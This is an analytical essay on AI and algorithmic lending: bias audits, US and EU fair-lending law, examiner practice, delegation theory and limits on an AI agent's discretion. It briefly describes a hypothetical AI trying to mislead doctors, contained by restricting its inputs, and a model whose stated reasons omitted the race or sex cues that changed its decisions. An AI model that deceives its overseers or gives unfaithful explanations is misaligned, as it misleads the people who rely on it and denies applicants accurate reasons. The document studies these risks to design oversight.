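Researchers could test this by repeating Ayres and Siegelman's paired audit of car dealers, with simulated buyers bargaining against a seller's agent. They would need to signal race or sex with several kinds of cue, such as names, dialect and direct statements. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that an audit using only one kind of cue would disagree with the majority of cues about which group a model favoured in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender.

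## Who can inspect the decision, and what the law requires

An auditor can have software decide the same loan application again with only the applicant's race changed, and can repeat this test thousands of times. An investigator can't test a loan officer this way, because the officer would remember the application. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect, and this difference is central to its case.

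A person who turns down an applicant may hide the real reason or not know it. A lender that builds a model has to choose its objective, inputs and training data. If it records those choices and keeps the data, an investigator can retrain the model with a different choice and see how the results change. Kleinberg and colleagues say this works only if the law makes firms keep these records and open them to inspection. Otherwise outsiders learn very little. Even Coots and colleagues, who had every input to one lender's model, did not get its risk scores.

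### Testing a pricing rule in advance

Other legal scholars accept that automated pricing makes some checks easier, but doubt that the law's traditional checks will work well. Those checks start with the inputs used to set a price, which must not include race. A lender can guarantee that its formula excludes race, but not that a broker who meets the customer ignores it. Even so, excluding race may do little to reduce racial gaps in prices.

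These scholars ran a simulation based on records of mortgage applicants in Boston, with about fifty facts on each person. Removing race from the inputs hardly changed the differences in predicted default between White, Black and Hispanic applicants. When they also removed the ten inputs most closely correlated with race, the differences shrank but did not disappear, because the remaining inputs together still contained much of the same information. The defaults were simulated, so the results don't show how large the differences are at any real lender.

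Removing race from a pricing model can also widen a racial gap in prices. Suppose a credit score leaves out rent payments, and Black applicants with a score of 660 repay as reliably as White applicants with 690. A model that uses race can account for this, while a model without it will charge the Black applicants too much. On the platform that Coots and colleagues audited, adding race would instead have raised Black borrowers' prices.

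Reading the formula may not help much either. If income and savings tend to rise together, a model trained on one sample of past loans may rely on income, and a model trained on another may rely on savings, even though the two make nearly the same predictions. An investigator who asks which input caused a racial gap may therefore get an answer that depends on the sample.

The scholars propose testing the prices instead. Before a lender uses a formula, a regulator would run it on a fixed set of applicants and compare the prices each group would get. This also allows a fair comparison between lenders. Two lenders with the same formula can have different racial gaps in their actual prices because different people apply to them, but their gaps would be identical if both were tested on the same 1,000 applicants. The regulator would still have to choose the applicants for the test, decide which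 differences between them justify a different price, and set the largest acceptable gap.

### Testing a language model

An auditor can test a language model in advance too, but has to measure a range of answers instead of a single one. Suppose a model approves 80% of one group's applications and 78% of another's. If the auditor sends each file once, they would need about 6,500 files from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Pairs of files that differ only in a name would require fewer. A language model is still much easier to test than a loan officer, because nobody could give a loan officer 13,000 test applications.

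A single decision is harder to reconstruct. If a lender reruns a refused application ten times and the model approves it seven times, the applicant's finances alone cannot explain the refusal. An investigator would need the exact prompt, the model version, its settings and the original answer. If the lender rents the model and the supplier later withdraws that version, the investigator can't rerun the decision even with a complete record.

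A lender also can't guarantee what a language model takes into account. The lender can delete the box for race, but letters and bank statements contain names, places and ways of writing that can hint at it. Tripathy and Buckmann found that a model could represent the difference between Black and White names internally while approving both groups equally often.

The result may also not hold once the prompt changes, as Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments showed. A fixed set of test files is not enough to test a pricing agent, because its later offers depend on the customer's replies.

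### One policy or thousands of decisions

The law also makes it easier to challenge an algorithm than the scattered decisions of many employees. Around 2008, borrowers sued mortgage lenders over the interest and fees that employees and brokers had added above the par rate. They could not show how each broker had decided, so they challenged the lenders' policy of allowing discretion.

In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court made such cases much harder. About 1.5 million women had tried to sue Wal-Mart together over pay and promotions, which the company largely left to local managers. The court held that they could not sue as one class because they had not shown that a common policy connected the managers' decisions. It treated a policy of leaving decisions to managers as the opposite of a uniform practice. In 2013 a federal appeals court applied the ruling to borrowers challenging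 discretionary pricing at the mortgage lender Countrywide, and did not let them sue as a class. The class actions over dealers' markups had ended in settlements years before *Dukes*.

A lender that prices every loan with one formula has a single policy, so its customers can more easily show that they share a complaint. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in May 2025 that job applicants aged 40 and over could provisionally pursue an age discrimination claim together, because they all raised the question of whether Workday's software disadvantaged them. This early ruling applied a lower standard than the one in *Dukes*.

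The difference gives companies a reason to leave decisions to employees. A lender that replaces biased employees with a less biased formula may face a greater risk of a class action, because the remaining bias comes from a single policy. A language model with the same prompt in every branch would probably also count as one policy, even though its answers vary. If each branch wrote its own prompt, the lender could argue that it had no common policy, much as Wal-Mart did.

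### Disparate impact after July 2026

Making a result easier to prove is of little use if the law doesn't prohibit it. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that removed the test. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* also states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability.

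Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has covered neutral criteria only if they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. The new rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who may join special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, published by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change, sets out the old and new wording.

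The CFPB's main argument is that the regulation must match the words of the Act. NCLC replies that the Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, and that the Supreme Court found disparate impact liability in an employment law with the same phrase. Regulators had agreed with that reading for decades, and Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently accepted it. The rule changes what the CFPB will enforce but does not settle what the Act means. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so a borrower can still ask a court to reject the CFPB's view.

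Opponents have also challenged the rule in court. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026, arguing among other things that the CFPB had allowed only 32 days for comments and had not answered them adequately. On 29 October the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second lawsuit, in Massachusetts, against all three changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC is one of the organisations representing the two groups.

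The effect of the rule depends on the kind of loan. The program described earlier charged a higher markup to customers who don't compare offers, and so charged Black customers more on average. If a car lender used it without intending to disadvantage anyone by race, the CFPB would have no reason to object under the amended regulation. A mortgage lender could still face a claim under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that this law does cover disparate impact. In January 2026 the housing department proposed repealing its own disparate-impact regulation, but repeal would not overturn the ruling.

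State law fills part of the gap for other loans. NCLC reports that every state except Mississippi has a law against credit discrimination, though not all of these laws clearly cover disparate impact. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that the state's law may cover it. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, after alleging that the company's underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. One input was the average default rate at the applicant's college. Lawyers writing on Mondaq therefore advise lenders to keep testing for disparate impact.

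### Reasons for a refusal

The 2026 rule left in place the duty to explain a refusal. Under Regulation B, a lender that turns down an applicant must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough, and neither is "The AI said so," as Peter Idziak, a lawyer who advises mortgage companies, points out in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026).

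A lender can work out the reasons for a scoring model's decision by changing one input at a time and seeing which changes raise the applicant's score most. A language model can write a fluent explanation for any decision, but the explanation may not describe what changed the answer. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, the model's reasoning never mentioned race or sex, even where changing one of them had reversed the decision. A lender can better check an explanation by changing the stated reason and running the file again. If the letter gives high debts as the reason and the model still rejects the same applicant with low debts, the lender has given her a reason that is wrong or, at best, incomplete.

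The duty to give reasons also has a large gap for pricing. A borrower who accepts a more expensive loan than she asked for has not been refused credit, so Regulation B doesn't entitle her to reasons for the price. Most of the harm from dealers' markups fell on borrowers in this position.

### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies as high-risk any system that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores, except those used to detect fraud. Suppliers will have to manage the system's risks, check its training data for bias, keep technical documentation, log its operation and design it so that people can oversee it. Lenders will have to assess a system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it. Anyone significantly affected by a resulting decision will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

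These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. EU data protection law already gives people some rights. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that a person affected by an automated credit assessment can demand an understandable explanation of how it used their data, and that a copy of the formula would not be enough.

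The Act allows suppliers to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. Many US lenders keep such data from the people who build their models. Under the Act, the supplier of a credit scoring system generally checks its own compliance before selling it, so an independent inspection before the sale is not guaranteed. The Act's category for credit scoring covers judgements of creditworthiness, but may not include a separate program that sets a lender's margin according to what a borrower will accept.

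### What examiners ask lenders to do

Most US lenders' models never come before a court, so inspection depends largely on bank examiners. Black and colleagues found that lenders worried more about regular fair lending examinations than about lawsuits. Examiners visit whether or not anyone suspects discrimination, whereas the federal agency responsible for employment discrimination almost always waits for a complaint.

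Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a fair lending team. These teams usually sort models by risk and give the most thorough tests to those that approve or price loans. Some keep green, yellow and red lists of inputs, where red inputs are forbidden and yellow ones need further study. A lawyer at one lender said the lender documented its searches for less discriminatory models mainly "to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam". Insurers did not face the same examinations, and an outside vendor who worked with them saw no regular testing.

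This is good evidence that inspection changes what companies do, but weaker evidence that borrowers benefit, because Black and colleagues interviewed people about their procedures and did not measure the resulting loans. Company policy could also let executives reject a fair lending team's advice, although the executives then took on the legal risk.

Examiners also have wide discretion. Interviewees complained that regulators had never specified which measure of disparity to use or how large a gap was acceptable. What lenders test for therefore depends partly on what they expect examiners to ask. After the CFPB published a paper on inferring race from surnames and addresses, many lenders adopted its method. An engineer reported that lenders tested mostly for race and sex, although the law protects other groups, because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

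Sexton, citing Reuters, reported in June 2026 that AI came up in every bank examination, and that examiners asked about suppliers, customer data and human oversight. But the general guidance on models that regulators issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

On 4 November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners with these systems. The title is the US government's new term for AI in general, and the framework covers credit decisions among other uses. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible harm from a failure grows, with less autonomy and more direct human oversight for the most consequential uses. It says, for example, that a simple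 program with authority to start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Ranking AI agents by the harm they could do is sensible, since a crude agent that sets prices can do more damage than a sophisticated one that only advises.

The OCC's framework creates no new requirements for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains. Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) reports that banks usually follow such guidance closely anyway.

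Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that the OCC's framework fails to address the risk that AI will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. It also objects that the OCC does not hold boards and senior managers ultimately responsible, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk, as NJTODAY.NEWS reported in *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The objection about inconsistency seems the weakest. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category but also offers a method for ranking AI uses by risk, and a bank can rank those uses without making AI its own category. The objection about unexplained rejections matters more. Banks must give reasons for refusals whatever the framework contains, but applicants can rarely tell whether those reasons are accurate,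 so they depend on examiners to check.

Better Markets also wants independent audits of lending models, which would make inspection less dependent on regulators' changing priorities. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation have told their examiners to focus on material financial risks instead of process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. If examiners apply the same approach to fair lending, lenders will have less reason to search for less discriminatory models and record what they find.

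## How much discretion to give an agent, decision by decision

Examiners can check an AI agent's decisions afterward, but a lender must first choose which decisions the agent may make alone. Economists have studied a general form of this problem since the 1970s. They use "agent" for anyone, including a loan officer or a piece of software, that decides on behalf of someone else, called the principal. The agent has more information about the case than the principal but is biased toward a slightly different result. Discretion is worth granting when the agent's information improves decisions more than its bias worsens them.

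### Information against bias

*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) summarises the standard model, which comes from Bengt Holmström. Suppose a broker does work worth between nothing and $1,000 on each loan, with every amount equally likely. The lender wants the fee to equal the value of the work, t (in thousands of dollars), which only the broker knows. The broker prefers a fee of t + b, where b is its bias. The lender's loss is the square of the difference between the fee and t, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The lender can't pay the broker to be honest and can only restrict which fees the broker may choose.

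With no discretion, the best single fee is $500, and the expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. With full discretion, the broker overcharges by b every time, so the loss is b². If the broker wants an extra $200, b is 0.2 and the loss is 0.040, so the lender does better by giving this biased broker full discretion than by charging everyone the same fee.

A cap on the fee lowers the expected loss further. With a cap of c, the broker charges t + b when t is below c − b, and c when t is between c − b and 1. The best single fee for the capped jobs is the average of t over that range, (c − b + 1)/2, and setting c equal to this gives c = 1 − b. For a bias of $200, the best cap is $800 and the expected loss, b² − (4/3)b³, is 0.029.

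| Broker's bias | No discretion | Full discretion | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| $200 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| $400 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| $500 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

At a bias of $400, full discretion is worse than none, but a cap still makes some discretion worthwhile. At a bias of $500, the best cap falls to $500, and the broker's knowledge no longer helps the lender.

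The $800 cap affects only the largest jobs. A customer whose job is worth $600 or less still pays $200 too much, and these overcharges make up 82% of the remaining loss. Under the cap, customers whose jobs are worth more than $800 pay too little. If the broker overcharged only Black customers, and the jobs were otherwise alike, the cap would cut the average racial price gap from $200 to $140.

A cap is not always the best limit. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that a principal should let the agent choose freely within a range when their aims are similar enough. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives a case where a short menu is better. Suppose the right fee is either $400 or $900 and the broker wants $100 more. If the lender permits only those two fees, the broker picks the right one each time, because when the right fee is $400, the broker would like $500, which is closer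 to $400 than to $900. No cap can achieve this. Jia also proves that a principal who knows only the average case should draw the cap at random to protect itself against the worst possible mix of cases. That would be hard to defend in lending, since two identical customers could face different caps by luck.

A lender can also set a budget across many loans. If ten fees must average $500, a broker that wants an extra $200 on every loan can't charge it, and does best by charging more for larger jobs and less for smaller ones. The expected loss falls to about 0.008 per loan. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner, 2022) shows that such a budget can keep discretion useful even when the agent's bias is so large that it should have no discretion over any decision taken alone. But a budget doesn't prevent favouritism. A broker that wants an extra $200 only from Black customers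 can charge everyone else less and still average $500, which leaves the full $200 gap between Black customers and everyone else.

Lenders seldom know an agent's bias in advance. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, found that a principal who doesn't know the bias and is especially averse to large errors should give all agents the same cap. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, applied similar reasoning to AI and proved that a person should be willing to hand over every kind of decision only if the AI's values are nearly identical to her own. A much looser match can be enough for a particular kind of decision if the AI is better informed than she is, which is a good reason to set an agent's authority separately for each decision.

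Bias in the model is measured against a set of aims that the model assumes. If those are the aims of a lender that wants profit, an agent that charges each customer as much as she will accept has no bias. For the decisions below, the standard is a price that covers cost and risk, and equal treatment of customers who are alike in those respects.

### One error in every case

Holmström's model has only one agent, so it doesn't cover what happens when one agent replaces many. Suppose each of 100 loan officers charges Black customers slightly more or less than similar White customers, and these differences are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 20 basis points. If the officers make equal numbers of loans, their differences partly cancel, and the lender's overall gap has a standard deviation of only 2 basis points. If the lender replaces them with one agent whose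 difference has a standard deviation of 10 basis points, the agent will typically be fairer than an individual officer, but the lender's overall gap will typically be five times as large as before.

Only independent errors cancel like this. If every officer also added 15 basis points for Black customers, a lender with 1,000 officers would have the same 15-basis-point gap as a lender with ten. The car dealers' markups tended to be higher for Black buyers, so having thousands of dealers did not average out the difference.

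The same arithmetic applies to a person who tries several lenders. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) starts from the fact that the probabilities of independent errors multiply. If five lenders each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly refusing a good applicant, the chance that all five refuse her is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If all five use the same model and it makes the same error everywhere, the chance is 20%. Even a shared model with a 10% error rate would leave her far more likely to be refused by all five than if the lenders made independent errors 20% of the time.

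Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many firms algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can make the firms' decisions worse overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate for any one firm than the alternative.

The best field evidence comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used one supplier, pymetrics, to screen applicants with online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which is more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. When pymetrics ran a sample of applicants through hundreds of its models, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected from all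 of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

Some of those people may have been unsuited to all the jobs, so the excess isn't necessarily all error. Bommasani and colleagues also compared their data with an experiment that sent invented résumés to 108 large US companies, where the rejections did fit the pattern expected if employers decided independently. But the invented résumés were about equally appealing, which removed an ordinary reason for employers to agree. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the effect of sharing a supplier.

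Buying language models from different suppliers offers limited protection against shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites a measurement of more than 350 models, which agreed on roughly 60% of their wrong answers.

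Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the danger is overstated. If employers have a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people go without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm, because an employer that loses its first choice hires the next person on the list. They expect the same in lending, assuming that lenders have roughly fixed sums to lend. That assumption fits a small bank with limited deposits better than the US mortgage market, where lenders can sell any loan that meets Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's standard. Hedden and Raghavan agree that when firms accept everyone above a fixed cutoff, a person has a better chance of being accepted by at least one if the firms use different algorithms.

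They argue more convincingly that discrimination is easier to find in a single algorithm. Suppose margins vary between customers with a standard deviation of 50 basis points, and 20% of customers are Black and the rest White. An auditor needs about 1,200 loans for an 80% chance of detecting a racial gap of 10 basis points. An agent that makes 1,000 loans a day makes that many in just over a day, whereas an officer who makes 100 a year needs 12 years. A lender that looks for errors can therefore stop an agent's much sooner than an officer's.

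### What each limit leaves in place

A lender can restrict an agent in at least nine ways, and each deals with a different source of harm.

| Limit | Harm it reduces | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the price | Extreme overcharging | Unequal prices below the cap |
| Flat fee for arranging a loan | Raising the price to earn commission | Steering customers to whichever lender or product pays most |
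| Fixed objective | Pursuit of the agent's own aims | Harm that serves the objective, such as charging more to people who don't compare offers |
| Permitted inputs | Direct use of race and irrelevant facts | Stand-ins for race among the permitted facts |
| Standardised text | Advantages of a polished writing style | Effects of the standard wording itself |
| Repeated runs that must agree | Random variation | Errors that recur in every run |
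| Referral to a person | Ignorance of facts outside the model | The person's own bias and inconsistency |
| Outcome monitoring | Group-wide errors in price or predicted risk | Wrongful refusals, since nobody sees whether those applicants would have repaid |
| Reversal of errors | Lasting financial loss | Harm that money can't repair |

Capping one of an agent's actions does not limit the others. In *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (Li, 2026), small language models acted as borrowers. In each round they could borrow to buy more of an asset, sell some of it to repay debt, or do nothing. In some markets every borrower saw these options in the same order, which should not have mattered. Markets where borrowing came first ended with 58% more debt than markets where repaying came first. The rules capped borrowing but did not require anyone to repay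 early. They let through 41% of the difference between these markets in requested borrowing, and 93% of the difference in repayment. Similarly, a lender that caps only an agent's interest rates leaves it free to vary fees, loan length and the products it mentions.

Li's experiment also shows a weakness of standardised text. A common format treats customers alike, but any effect it has reaches all of them at once. Debt varied about twice as much between markets with a common order as between markets that mixed the orders. A lender could randomise the order so that the effects cancel out, but each customer's outcome would then depend partly on luck.

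Giving an agent only a few inputs limits the damage a bad agent can do. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, imagine an AI that may be trying to mislead doctors. The doctors know that 25% of patients need a treatment, and they treat a group only if the AI reports that at least half of it needs the treatment. If the only new fact the AI receives separates 1% of patients from the other 99%, a false report can cause wrong treatment for at most 1%, because reporting that half of the larger group needs treatment would contradict the known 25%. The restriction also limits how much an honest AI can help. Most lending software isn't hostile, so this bound is most useful for a new agent with little testing.

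Cohen and colleagues explain when repeated runs help. Suppose a model refuses 10 out of 100 good applicants every time because people like them were missing from its training data. Each of the other 90 has a separate 20% chance of being refused on each run. A single run wrongly refuses 28 people on average. If the lender refuses only after three refusals in a row, that falls to about 11, nearly all of them from the first 10. But the rule also helps bad applicants. One whom the model refuses 80% of the time on a single run would be refused only 51% of the time. It is safer to treat disagreement between runs as a reason to look for more facts than as grounds for approval.

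Using a second model to check the first is a weaker safeguard than it seems. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared TypeSafe's Jev, the model Priest used to settle complaints, with language models that applied the same grading rules. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors.

Monitoring can find errors that the earlier limits don't prevent. The platform that Coots and colleagues audited gave employees no discretion, and its mistakes about risk became visible only in repayments. Monitoring works best on a fixed schedule. The lenders whom Black and colleagues interviewed tested their models largely because examiners came regularly. Reversal is slower, and British borrowers are still waiting for compensation on car loans that date back to 2007.

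The OCC's framework, the most direct official advice on an agent's authority, ties autonomy to possible harm. In the delegation model, the value of discretion also depends on what the agent knows that a rule could not use, which differs greatly between setting a price and responding to a borrower in trouble.

### The price of a loan above the charge for risk

An agent has little useful information to add when a lender sets a loan's margin. The risk model has already set the charge for default risk, and the lender knows what it costs to process a loan. In conversation, the agent mostly learns how much the customer will accept. Using that information can raise profit, but it doesn't make the price reflect cost more accurately. The agent should therefore have no discretion over the margin. The lender can set one margin for all customers with the same risk and type of loan, and the agent can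 explain the price and answer questions.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour for freight. Their formula sets every price, so a broker can replace its language model without changing what it pays carriers. They tested the formula in 6,750 negotiations against carriers simulated by a language model, and 75.8% ended in a deal.

A lender that charges a fixed margin will lose some customers who have a cheaper offer elsewhere. It could let the agent match any written offer from a rival, down to a set minimum, and tell every customer at the start that it does this. People who don't shop around would still pay more on average. But the lender would have a record of why it gave each discount, which car lenders lacked when dealers set the markups.

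Fixed margins prevent an agent from raising the price of a loan, but it may still steer customers to a more expensive one, so it should show every loan a customer qualifies for, with its full cost. The lender also needs to compare total costs, including fees, across groups of customers. If the margin turns out to be too high, everyone has overpaid by a known amount, so refunds are simple to calculate.

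### A borderline application

New facts can change the decision for an applicant near the cutoff. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose estimated risk of default is below 10%, and one applicant's estimate is 10.5% because of a court judgment on her credit report. If a court has since cancelled the judgment, her true risk might be 6%. An agent can find this out by asking her and checking the court record, which a scoring model can't do.

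Without such facts, the lender expects to do about equally well at the cutoff whether it lends or not, so a mistake about someone at 9.8% or 10.2% costs it almost nothing. But the applicant may gain or lose a car that she needs for work. This difference favours an agent that can look for reasons to approve but can't refuse anyone by itself.

The agent could ask every applicant who scores just above or below the cutoff the same questions, verify the answers and enter them in fixed fields. The scoring model would then run again. The agent could choose how to search, but not how much each fact counts, so a well-written letter should carry no more weight than a clumsy one. The lender would still need to test whether the agent searches equally hard for everyone.

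Some facts, such as a supplier's first-hand knowledge of a customer, won't fit any data field. Cases that depend on such facts can go to a person, as long as the lender tracks how that person's decisions turn out, since most of the bail judges did worse than their tool.

The scoring model may still be wrong about whole groups of applicants just below the cutoff, and refusing them produces no repayment records that would reveal the error. A lender could approve a small random share of these applicants and see whether they repay. Hedden and Raghavan point out that even a little random variation can supply information a single algorithm would otherwise never collect. These loans cost the lender little, for the same reason that borderline mistakes do, but an applicant who loses the draw may reasonably feel the decision was arbitrary.

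### A request for relief from payments

A rigid rule can do serious harm when a borrower who can't make her payments asks for a hardship concession, such as a three-month break. A lender that requires a letter of dismissal, for example, would turn away a worker whose hours were cut or a woman who left her job to care for a parent. They may need the break as much as someone who was laid off, and refusing them can lead to repossession.

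Suppose 100 borrowers ask for a break and 30 of them need it. The rule helps the 18 who have a letter and refuses the other 12. An agent that considers each borrower's whole situation helps 28 of the 30, but also gives breaks to 6 people who don't need one. If an unnecessary break does 1 unit of harm and refusing a person in need does 10, the rule's errors do 120 units of harm and the agent's do 26.

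The delegation model also implies that a fixed rule loses more when the right answer varies more from case to case. If the right fee in the earlier example ranged up to $2,000 instead of $1,000, the loss from a single fixed fee would quadruple to 0.333, while the loss from full discretion with a $200 bias would stay at 0.040. Anesi and Seidmann show that this pattern has exceptions, but it holds in Holmström's model when the range widens evenly on both sides. Hardship varies in ways that no one can list in advance. During the pandemic, for example, human underwriters adapted and lending software did not.

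The agent should therefore have discretion, but mainly to help applicants. Anyone who passes a simple test, such as proof of dismissal, would get a standard break automatically. The agent could grant the same break to others or extend it to perhaps six months at most, but would have to refer any proposed refusal to a person. Fudenberg and Liang reach a similar result for medical treatment. They find that when no more than a third of patients need treatment and doctors partly trust the AI, the best additional facts to give the AI are those that can show a patient needs treatment but can never count against her.

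Overly generous decisions are also easier to correct. The lender can review a break after three months and end it, but it can't easily return a car it has repossessed and sold. For the same reason, the lender can grant the break if repeated runs of the agent disagree. A yearly budget for extra help would limit the total cost, though it would force the agent to choose between borrowers.

Discretion that can only help people may still help them unequally. In Kentucky, judges followed a recommendation of lenient bail more often for White defendants than for Black defendants. Priest's experiments suggest that an agent's decision could also depend on how a borrower words her request. The lender can reduce both risks by having the agent ask every borrower the same questions and comparing who receives extra help. The lender should also write to borrowers who have missed a payment but have not asked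 for help, because an agent that only answers requests will never consider them.
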